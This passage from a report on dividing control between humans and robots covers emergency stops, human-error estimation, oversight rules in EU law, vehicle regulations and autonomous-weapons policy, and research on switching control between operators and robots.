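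The Bureau of Indian Standards guide acknowledges that data on probabilities are rare, so the estimates are usually subjective, and that numerical scores can give a false impression of accuracy. It attributes the benefit to working through the hazards systematically rather than to the precision of the result. That is a good reason to use a matrix to decide which hazards to investigate first, but not to choose between rankings when someone could die.

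### Stops that outrank other commands

Some safety functions have a fixed rank whatever the result of the assessment. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. The designer must also make sure that a person can decide to press the button without having to consider the consequences. This takes work beforehand because some equipment must keep running after the stop. A magnetic clamp, for example, would drop its load if it lost power. The stop must not interfere with freeing a trapped person. The designer can combine it with other functions, such as reversing the motion, if that reduces the harm.

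An emergency stop does not replace guards. ISO 13850 also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so the rule gives priority to stopping only on machines where stopping helps.

A robot can also stop itself. If someone opens an interlocked gate while dangerous parts are moving, the gate's switch triggers a stop. A light curtain can do the same when someone steps into the danger zone. Engineers call this a protective stop on industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops.

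Together, the emergency and protective stops give priority to halting the robot, whether a person or a sensor triggers the stop. If the operator commands the arm forward while a light curtain detects someone beside it, the arm stops. The protective stop is an exception to the human-first rule, but it is easy to justify where someone could lose a hand if the arm kept moving and a mistaken stop delays work by only a few seconds.

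Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

The normal stop is partly intended to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy. An operator who only wants to pause the work needs a control that halts the robot without dropping its load. Without one, she will use the emergency stop, and her colleagues will learn to treat it as routine.

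ISO 10218 covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so it can't settle every case in shared control. It doesn't cover a drilling robot above an open pavement, for instance, and it also excludes medical robots, military robots and aids for physically impaired people. The 2025 edition doesn't use the phrase "collaborative robot" because safe collaboration depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is safe to bump into while it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a drill.

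### Estimating human error

The limit calculation relied on the operator catching 60% of bad holes. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating such rates. One of the oldest is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants. The analyst breaks a task into steps, assigns each a probability of error, adjusts for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

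To block a bad hole, the operator has to look at the proposed spot, recognise the danger and press the button in time. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94, she succeeds about 60% of the time, so d is about 0.6. If she looks at the spot only 60% of the time at the end of a long shift, d falls to about 0.45 and deaths under human priority rise from 4 per million holes to 5.5, which exceeds the limit. The contractor could respond by shortening the shift, an option it would not have seen from an overall guess at d.

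Adding a second operator helps less when the two checks are not independent. If two people each miss 40% of bad holes independently, both miss only 16%. But the second may assume that the first has already checked. When the second check depends heavily on the first, THERP puts the probability of a second miss after a first one halfway between 0.4 and 1, at 0.7. Both then miss 28% of bad holes. Human and robot errors can also be dependent, because dust that blinds the robot's sensor may obscure the operator's video too.

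The main weakness of these methods is that they rely on guessed rates. Many of THERP's figures rest on expert judgement about control rooms full of dials, and may not hold for a person watching a robot on a screen. The methods also handle slips better than mistaken decisions, such as the operators' decision to switch off the pumps at Three Mile Island. If the analysts can say only that d is between 0.45 and 0.75, the estimate for human priority ranges from 5.5 deaths down to 2.5. The designer should check a limit against the pessimistic figure, 5.5.

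### Unsafe commands with nothing broken

An estimate also omits any hazard that nobody thought of. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for accidents in which every part works as designed. They list the losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and examine each command in it. A command can be unsafe if it is not given, is given at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, lasts too long or too short a time, or is given in circumstances that make it dangerous.

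| How the operator's "stop" can be unsafe | What happens at the office block |
|---|---|
| She doesn't give it | The screen shows where the hole will go but not the cracked brickwork around it |
| She gives it when stopping is dangerous | The arm halts abruptly and shakes loose a piece of cladding |
| She gives it too late | The drill has already entered the wall |
| It ends too soon | A colleague restarts the drill while someone is inspecting the hole |

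The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. Often the person or the software is working from wrong information. For instance, the software may treat the pavement as closed because a worker marked it closed that morning, before someone moved the fence. A search for broken parts would miss this error, just as it would have missed the danger of the suppressed braking in the Uber car.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether a ranking meets a limit, but it can show that the limit calculation lacks a term. The second row of the table is an example, because the calculation assumed that a mistaken veto never hurts anyone.

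Suppose that one mistaken veto in 10,000 kills someone. The operator wrongly blocks about 20,000 of the 999,000 good holes, which adds about 2 deaths. Human priority now causes about 6 deaths per million holes, which also exceeds the limit. Neither ranking is acceptable, so the engineers have to change the design.

| Change to the design | Deaths per million holes, robot priority | Deaths per million holes, human priority |
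|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| A gentler stop halves the danger of a mistaken veto | 10 | 5 |
| A better display raises d to 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| A fence prevents nine deaths in ten | 1 | 0.6 |

The gentler stop only just meets the limit, so a small error in any of the estimates would mean the limit is still exceeded. The fence helps most because it protects people from both bad holes and bad stops. With the fence, both rankings meet the limit, so the contractor can go back to comparing costs.

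The people who write the standards disagree about whether it may choose the cheaper ranking at that point. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces part of a draft revision of ISO 12100, which went to a twelve-week vote on 20 July 2026. The draft defines "tolerable risk" as a level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least in line with the law. Two earlier drafts had received negative votes. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, which reports the position of the European Trade Union Confederation, calls tolerable risk one of the most contentious issues. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) describes the French objection that manufacturers might use the concept to accept risks they could have reduced.

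The objection is a good argument against treating a limit as a target. A contractor whose design causes 4 deaths per million holes should still put up a cheap fence, even though the design already meets the limit of 5. But the duty to keep reducing risk has to end somewhere. Once the fence is up, giving humans priority would prevent another 0.4 deaths per million holes and cost about €8 more per hole, or about €20 million for each death prevented. The contractor could probably save more lives by spending that money on something else.

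### Choosing a ranking with poor data

These death rates are too low to confirm by counting deaths. To be 95% confident that a ranking causes no more than 5 deaths per million holes, the contractor would need to drill about 600,000 holes without a death, which would take one robot twelve years.

A common response is precaution, which means not treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Precaution supports the human-first default, but the operator's mistakes may also kill people. When the evidence is poor on both sides, it is better to choose the arrangement that exposes fewer people to harm and is easier to reverse. For the drilling robot, that means fencing off the pavement before deciding on the veto.

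The contractor can then introduce robot priority in stages. At first the robot proposes each hole and the operator must approve it, while an inspector records which bad proposals the operator catches and which she misses. Next the robot drills without approval on ground-floor walls, where masonry can't fall far. It works higher up only after that, with the fence still in place.

Each stage should produce evidence for the next one. About 6,000 holes without a bad choice would give 95% confidence that e is below 0.0005, the rate at which robot priority meets the limit without a fence. That threshold still relies on the guess that one bad hole in 100 kills someone. Engineers could test the guess by drilling bad holes on purpose in a condemned building. If 300 bad holes produced no fall that could have killed anyone, the engineers could be 95% confident that the true figure was below 1 in 100.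 Neither test would cover any kind of wall the engineers left out.

The contractor should decide in advance what will give the robot more or less priority. Otherwise, after a long run without accidents, it will be tempted to explain away the first warning. Masonry landing outside the fence should restore the operator's veto even if it hits nobody. So should a software update, because the 6,000 good holes were evidence about the old software. The draft revision that Certifico reproduces adds a reference to AI whose behaviour changes by itself, and new clauses on remote software updates. If a robot keeps learning, the evidence gradually goes out of date, so the contractor has to keep sampling the robot's choices.

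Revising the ranking can also take priority away from the human. ISO 12100 notes that an acceptable design may stop being justifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with less risk. Suppose a new sensor reduced e to 0.0001. Without a fence, robot priority would then cause 1 death per million holes and human priority about 2.4, mostly through mistaken vetoes. If the engineers couldn't make stopping safer, the operator should lose her veto over individual holes.

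## What laws and weapons policy require of human control

The contractor may not be legally free to remove the operator's veto, even with good evidence that the drilling robot would kill fewer people by itself. Some laws guarantee a person a power over a machine regardless of how the costs or risks compare. These laws secure particular powers, such as monitoring, a veto or an override, rather than ranking humans above robots in general. Most of them bind the company that builds the machine.

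### Oversight under the AI Act

The broadest of these rules is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring or policing and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to

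- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list includes monitoring, a veto and an override, but the qualifier leaves room for exceptions. A surgical robot that stops the tool at a tissue boundary could probably comply. The robot has priority over the surgeon there, but she can move the boundary by holding down a pedal. A robot that let nobody in the operating theatre move the boundary would be much harder to defend.

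Article 14 requires human approval for only one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as images of their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

The duty on automation bias is weak because it concerns only awareness. A hospital could prove that its surgeons had attended a course on automation bias without showing that they catch more of the robot's mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, also want users to learn the system's known and likely limits, receive understandable information about its data processing, and get the reasons for what it proposes. Those reasons give a surgeon something to check the proposal against, which simply knowing that people trust machines too much does not.

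A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The European Union postponed these high-risk duties in 2026, shortly before the first were due to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws.

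### Supervisors of mobile machines

Factory and construction robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which binds manufacturers and applies from 20 January 2027. As originally written, this regulation and the AI Act could both cover a machine with an AI safety function. In May 2026, negotiators amending the AI Act agreed that its high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to machinery, and that the European Commission could instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Commission's additions will therefore determine how much of the AI Act's Article 14 applies to a drilling robot.

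The Machinery Regulation has its own rule on supervising autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors, which travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Where supervision is relevant, the manufacturer must build in a function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alerts her to danger. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. She must also be able to see the area where the machine is working, directly or on a screen. If the function is off, the machine must not run.

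The law deliberately limits the supervisor as well as the machine. Someone steering a tractor from a distant office could easily drive it into a ditch or hit a farmhand, so the law gives her a veto and slightly more control, but not a full override. The argument from correction supports the same division of control.

Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must also stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If the drilling robot moved along the wall autonomously, the contractor could let it choose the holes without asking anyone, but would still need a person who can stop it.

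### Drivers and driverless cars

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds its member states but not the United States, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Since 2016, it has allowed systems that influence the driving if they meet UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Since July 2022, a car using an automated driving system that complies with national law has satisfied the convention's requirement to have a driver.

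The UN regulations bind manufacturers that sell cars in countries applying them. Under Regulation 79, the driver must be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For lane-keeping systems, overriding must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of five kilograms. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give a warning if not.

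Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive the car within a motorway lane. The driver can take over by turning the wheel hard enough to rule out an accidental nudge. But if the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. The HAVEit engineers had let the driver take back control in an emergency partly because the law at the time required it. The newer rule allows the car to override the driver briefly when there is hardly time for the driver to correct a mistake.

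A vehicle without a driver has nobody inside who can override the system. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a global regulation on automated driving and sent it forward for adoption. The regulation requires the manufacturer to make a case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe, to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and to report how the vehicles perform on the road. The benchmark for the system's driving is a competent and careful human driver. The reporting is necessary because a good result before approval can't show that the system will handle every street.

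### The American directive on weapons

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It binds the American armed forces and their weapons programmes. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

The directive's central sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed minimum. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that the phrase requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target might therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

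The directive is firmer on procedure, requiring senior officials to review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive doesn't guarantee anyone a veto over an individual attack.

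American diplomats have defended this flexibility. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, they rejected the term "human control" at the UN talks in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. But a commander can act in good faith and still know very little about what the weapon will do.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) tried to agree on the elements of a new set of rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon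 can carry out autonomously. They should also prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without human intervention, and take steps against automation bias.

Under the draft, states were to make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, that it could destroy or deactivate itself, or both. The draft therefore did not require a veto, since a drone that switches itself off after an hour would meet that condition even if nobody could recall it in the meantime.

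The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a later meeting, records the chair's summary, which includes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. But the negotiators deleted parts of the text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States, they removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

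The loss of predictability matters most for control. In late August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked the parties to keep it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes adequate predictability and reliability as essential for meaningful human control. A commander who limits an attack to one valley for one hour has set real limits, but if she can't predict what the weapon will attack within them, she still has more authority over the attack than ability to control it.

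The parties also disagreed about what the agreed text meant. In another unofficial United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked during the talks whether people could exercise control indirectly in some situations, before the weapon selects and attacks a target. If they can, the references to control may secure only the right to decide whether to launch.

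Even the definition contains a ranking, because it separates weapons by who selects the actual target. The chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon seems to fall outside the definition if it attacks a particular formation that personnel have picked out. It falls inside if personnel specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects to attack.

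### The outcome of the review conference

The review conference that was to decide the next step ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under the compromise reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

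Most governments wanted to go further. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 favoured binding rules, with opponents including the United States, Russia and Israel. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. But any party to this convention can block a decision, even one that a large majority supports.

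For now, the only binding international rules on autonomous weapons are the general rules that apply to all weapons, such as the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. These rules bind states and people, but they don't specify who must be able to stop a weapon. Armies have begun to use weapons with some autonomy, including in Ukraine.

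### Strong control as the default

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more definite rule. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, on which higher numbers mean less human control.

| Level | Who selects the target | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | The human, from the program's suggestions | Chooses which target to attack |
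| 3 | The program | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | The program | Supervises, and can override the choice or abort the attack |
| 5 | The program | Nothing further after setting the goals and activating the weapon |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could permit a lower level of human control for a particular kind of weapon or setting only by international agreement and only if three conditions still held. People must be able to prevent or limit harm when the system fails, someone must be accountable for what it does, and a moral agent must make decisions that affect people's rights.

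Their default excludes even level 3, under which the weapon needs a person's approval for each attack. Approval gives a person strong power over a surgical robot, but with weapons, automation bias is more dangerous when a person approves a single target than when they choose between several. Choosing makes them compare the targets, whereas they can approve a single target by pressing a button without thinking much about it.

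The three conditions come from three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that the weapons would not comply with the laws of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which a change of a few pixels, too slight for a person to notice, led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich. In another test, a slightly altered model of a turtle was labeled a rifle. These tests date from the 2010s and classifiers have improved, but an enemy has every reason to look for such errors. The second objection is that there could be a responsibility gap, leaving nobody punishable for a war crime. The third is that attack by a machine violates human dignity, because the person attacked cannot appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

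The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer people by mistake. They could aim more accurately than soldiers, and hold their fire longer because they have no need to protect themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this argument leaves out effects beyond each battlefield. If the weapons spread to terrorists and oppressive regimes, start an arms race, or make wars easier to begin and too fast for people to control, the total harm could still rise. That is possible, but nobody has good estimates of either effect, so we can't yet tell whether the weapons would reduce or increase total harm.

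Amoroso and Tamburrini give missile defence as an example of a justified exception. If a rocket arrives ten seconds after the radar detects it, nobody has time to choose from a list of targets. The interceptor also attacks an object rather than a person, and a mistaken shot into empty sky does little harm. The case for an exception would be much weaker near an airport, where the object might be an airliner. They therefore want the level of human control to depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it perceives and decides. A radar that tracks rockets over open sea and a learned classifier that picks out vehicles in a town would get different levels, even if their manufacturers called both defensive.

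### One rule or several

Some lawyers and ethicists prefer one rule for every weapon. O'Connell and Asaro, as cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, hold that an operator must always decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Soldiers could learn such a rule easily, and investigators could check whether they had followed it. No government could avoid the rule by reclassifying a weapon. The objection from dignity, if it is right, also applies wherever the target is a person. At the September meeting, Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law, and a graded rule gives governments more to interpret.

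A single rule on human control has to cover both missile interceptors and drones that hunt people. A rule strict enough for the drones would ban the interceptors. Diplomats who need everyone's consent tend towards a looser rule, which allows both. Terms like "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" suggest that the required level of control depends on the situation, but they don't specify the level for each situation, so each government can set its own.

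A graded rule requires someone to decide which grade applies to each weapon. The ICRC's proposals make this easier by classifying weapons by their targets. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These remain military targets, whereas a civilian bus carrying troops may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Inspectors could check many of these limits before deployment by examining which targets the software recognises. That would be much easier than checking whether a commander had exercised appropriate judgment.

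The graded approach is better, provided that strict control is binding before anyone discusses exceptions. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a government that wanted weaker control for a new weapon would have to persuade the others. At present, governments that want stricter control have to persuade every party to the convention, and one refusal leaves all parties free to decide for themselves.

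### Working control or a person in the role

A rule requires effective human control only if a system could fail to comply even with a human supervisor present. Laws and weapons policies differ a good deal in whether they meet this test.

| Rule | Main power it secures | What a system could fail on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Monitoring, veto and override, where appropriate | A design that prevents effective oversight |
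| Machinery Regulation | Monitoring, stopping, starting and moving to safety | Poor information for the supervisor, or running with supervision switched off |
| UN Regulation 79 | Override of steering assistance | A wheel that takes too much force to turn |
| UN Regulation 171 | Override by a driver who remains responsible | No check on whether the driver is engaged |
| UN Regulation 157 | Override, except when it would cause an imminent collision | A wheel that does not return control to the driver |
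| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment, at an unspecified level | Inadequate testing, or a missing review |
| The UN experts' report of 2026 | Control and human judgment, in disputed forms | Nothing binding |

The 50-newton limit on the force needed to override the steering is the easiest requirement to test, because an engineer can measure it. Passing the test shows that the override works mechanically, but a light steering wheel doesn't help a driver who notices the danger too late. Regulation 171 adds a check on the driver's attention. This is an improvement, but a driver can watch the road and still misunderstand what the car is about to do.

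Article 14 is the most demanding of these rules as written. If a surgeon has 0.3 seconds to stop a tool before it reaches an artery, her stop button doesn't let her intervene usefully, and a provider that relied on it should fail the requirement of effective oversight. But neither Article 14 nor the other rules set a minimum share of the machine's mistakes that the supervisor must catch. A regulator could ask for the share caught, measured for instance in tests with inserted errors. The contractor would then have to prove the drilling operator's 60%.

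Some governments may accept a nominal human supervisor because they mainly want someone to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that this is unfair and can also fail in court. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A supervisor who could neither understand the weapon nor stop it may lack all four. A tribunal might then have to acquit her, leaving no one to convict for harm that a working veto might have prevented.

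## Transferring control between human and robot during a task

An override helps a supervisor only if the robot passes control to her properly when she uses it. Designers can turn a ranking into motor commands by blending the human's and the robot's commands or by switching control between them.

### How two safe commands can make an unsafe one

Blending uses the formula from the doorway example, u = αu_H + (1 − α)u_R, where α is the human's share of the command. One of the two commands might have been dangerous in that example, but blending can also fail when both are safe.

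Suppose the tracked robot is 50 centimetres wide and is heading for a round pillar, 60 centimetres thick, that stands 4 metres away. The operator steers 15 degrees to the left and the software 15 degrees to the right. Either course would take the robot's centre about a metre to the side of the pillar's centre, and 55 centimetres would be enough. With α at 0.6, the motors receive

0.6 × 15° − 0.4 × 15° = 3° to the left

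The robot's centre would then pass only 21 centimetres from the pillar's centre, so the robot would hit the pillar. It would also collide for any other α between about 0.24 and 0.76.

The safe courses form two separate groups, one on each side of the pillar. Averaging two courses from the same group gives another safe course, but averaging one from each can give an unsafe course between the groups. In mathematical terms, the set of safe commands is not convex. Blending speeds is often less risky. If 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second are both safe in an empty corridor, so is every speed in between.

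Many blending systems try to avoid the problem by treating the operator's input as a noisy sign of where she wants to go, then helping her get there. If the software correctly infers that she wants to pass on the left, it steers left too. Banik and Hovakimyan describe this approach in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), but object that such systems depend on accurate predictions and hand-tuned rules, and that the operator has to keep giving input.

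Changing α smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 as the danger grows doesn't solve the problem either, because α passes through the range in which the robot hits the pillar. Some systems blend forces on the control stick, so the operator can feel the disagreement and give way. But if neither the operator nor the robot gives way, equal and opposite forces leave the stick in the middle. So when the two have chosen different courses, the system has to follow one command instead of blending them.

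### A cost comparison for switching

Banik and Hovakimyan propose Flip-Team, a model of switching control. At each step, either side can ask for a transfer.

| Who has control | Who asks for a transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Nobody, or only one side | The human keeps control |
| Human | Both | The robot takes control |
| Robot | Nobody, or only the robot | The robot keeps control |
| Robot | Only the human | The human takes control with probability p |
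| Robot | Both | The human takes control |

Under the human-first rule for transfers, the human can take control without the robot's agreement, but the robot needs hers. Neither can give up control unless the other agrees, so the robot can't hand a task to someone who isn't responding. The probability that the human uses her override is p, which in practice depends on things like trust and workload.

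The model compares the expected future cost of each side having control, plus the cost of changing over. Let D be how much more it would cost to leave the robot in control than to have the human in control. A transfer costs the human h, for instance in mental effort, and costs the robot a if it takes part. An attempted override costs h and saves pD on average, so it is better than doing nothing if

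D > h/p

An agreed transfer costs h + a but always succeeds. It is better than doing nothing if D exceeds h + a, and better than an attempted override if D exceeds a/(1 − p).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, an operator whose p is 0.7 should override when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67. Above that range, an agreed transfer has a lower cost. If p is only 0.3, an override is worth attempting only when D exceeds 1, and by then an agreed transfer has a lower cost. An override can have the lowest cost only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator if p is below this threshold. If p stays above it, they suggest that she may be intervening too much and that designers could help her trust the robot more.

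They tested the model in a simulation of a drone descending to a target height. The "human" was a second control program, which corrected errors faster than the robot's program but with more effort. They set p at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight, and averaged the costs over 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Total cost | Transfers | Time under human control |
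|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human in control while the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team cost 6% less than permanent human control and 11% less than permanent robot control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. The reported policy also seems to conflict with the model, because the human attempts overrides alone in the first steps, when p is 0.3 and an agreed transfer would cost less.

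The threshold rule, which calls in the human when the drone is far from its target, did worse than never transferring control, although it made only about half as many transfers as Flip-Team. One reason may be that the model's penalty for a transfer grows with the drone's distance from its target, so the rule transfers control when the penalty is high.

### Do real operators fit the model?

The simulated task lasts three seconds. A transfer takes effect within a tenth of a second, and the new controller immediately works at full skill. Real people often need several seconds to take over, so a real operator might still be working out what was happening when the drone reached its target. Raising h, the penalty for a transfer, would not correct for this, because it makes the model transfer control less readily when the delay is a reason to start the transfer earlier.

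Banik and Hovakimyan also gave the program the true value of p. For real operators, they propose estimating it from how often the operator overrides the robot when she has the chance. But this does not distinguish an inattentive operator from an attentive one who has seen no reason to intervene. If the robot makes a mistake in one step out of 100 and she corrects every mistake, her estimated p is 0.01, and the system would keep sending her alerts. If the robot performs badly and she rightly corrects it most of the time, the system would treat her as too distrustful. A useful estimate would count only the occasions when she should intervene, which testers can create by inserting errors.

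The model also assumes that the robot needs the human's agreement to take control. This is dangerous outside a simulation because the robot can't take over if she faints while driving it.

### Taking control from an operator who looks away

An earlier design does let software take control from an inattentive operator. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) studied a remotely operated robot that can switch between joystick control and automatic driving in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. The operator and the software have equal authority to switch, so each can keep taking control back from the other, which the researchers call "conflict for control".

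The existing system, EMICS, compared the robot's motion with the motion that a route planner would recommend. If the difference was large, the software switched control between the human and the robot. An operator who slowed down to inspect something could lose control to the robot because the software treated slowing down as bad driving.

The new system, HierEMICS, adds a webcam that tracks the operator's head to judge whether she is paying attention to the screen. It also estimates her destination from the robot's distance and angle to each possible goal. The software checks seven rules in order and follows the first that applies. If the operator looks away while she is driving and the robot is moving, the software takes over. If she is paying attention and seems to be exploring a place of interest, she keeps control, even if her route is inefficient. The software considers the robot's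 motion error only after these checks.

Thirteen trained participants, 11 of them men, drove a simulated robot through a disaster site once with each system. They had to find five points of interest in two areas. They also had to rotate three-dimensional shapes in their heads, which competed for their attention.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Conflicts that experimenters noted | 9.92 | 4.77 |
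| Conflicts that participants reported | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Transfers started by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All transfers | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Completion time | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |

Ten participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five using EMICS. Completion time and reported workload didn't differ significantly between the two. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which wouldn't be significant either, but the test statistic implies about 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint.

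The improvement is large for such a small study, but control still switched about every 17 seconds, and conflicts arose about once a minute. The experiment can't separate the effects of head tracking and goal estimation because the researchers added them together. Panagopoulos and colleagues also note that expert operators might perform differently from university participants.

The rules also have a gap. If the operator parks the robot away from any place of interest and turns to speak to a colleague, the software takes control and may drive the robot away. In a damaged building, staying where it is would usually be better.

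Panagopoulos and colleagues proposed that later versions monitor conflicts as they emerge. Other recent systems collect more information about the operator. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) combines brain activity, muscle activity and eye movements into a score for how ready a person is to commit to an action. Software then checks that the action is feasible before the robot holds still, assists or carries it out. The researchers developed the system with data from 30 people but reserved only two people for the robot evaluation, too few to establish how well it works for others.

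### Brain signals that stop a robot

When a person notices a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response called the error-related potential, which an electrode cap can detect. Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes a system that monitors a remote operator for this signal. If the system detects the signal, it can slow the robot, stop it or return control to the operator. Formal rules also limit what the robot can do.

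The announcement gives no test results, and the publication list of the university's iHuman Lab includes no paper on the system. Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the work, says the brain responds to an error faster than a person can move a hand to fix it. That is a good reason to slow or stop the robot, but a weaker reason to return control to the operator, because the operator may have recognised the mistake without yet knowing what to do about it.

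Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues tested a simpler version in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, using an operator's brain signals to control a Baxter robot that was choosing between two objects. The signal indicates only that the robot's choice is wrong, which is enough to identify the right one when there are two options. With more options, the operator can veto a choice but not override it, because the signal doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues later combined brain signals with muscle signals, so that the operator could also correct the robot with gestures.

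A more basic limitation is that the signal doesn't always indicate a mistake. Wang, Chen and Lin, in *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a response to unexpected behaviour by the robot, which can be correct. For example, if the tracked robot brakes for a glass door that the operator can't see, the braking may surprise her. A system that then gave her control would take it from the robot when the robot had the better information.

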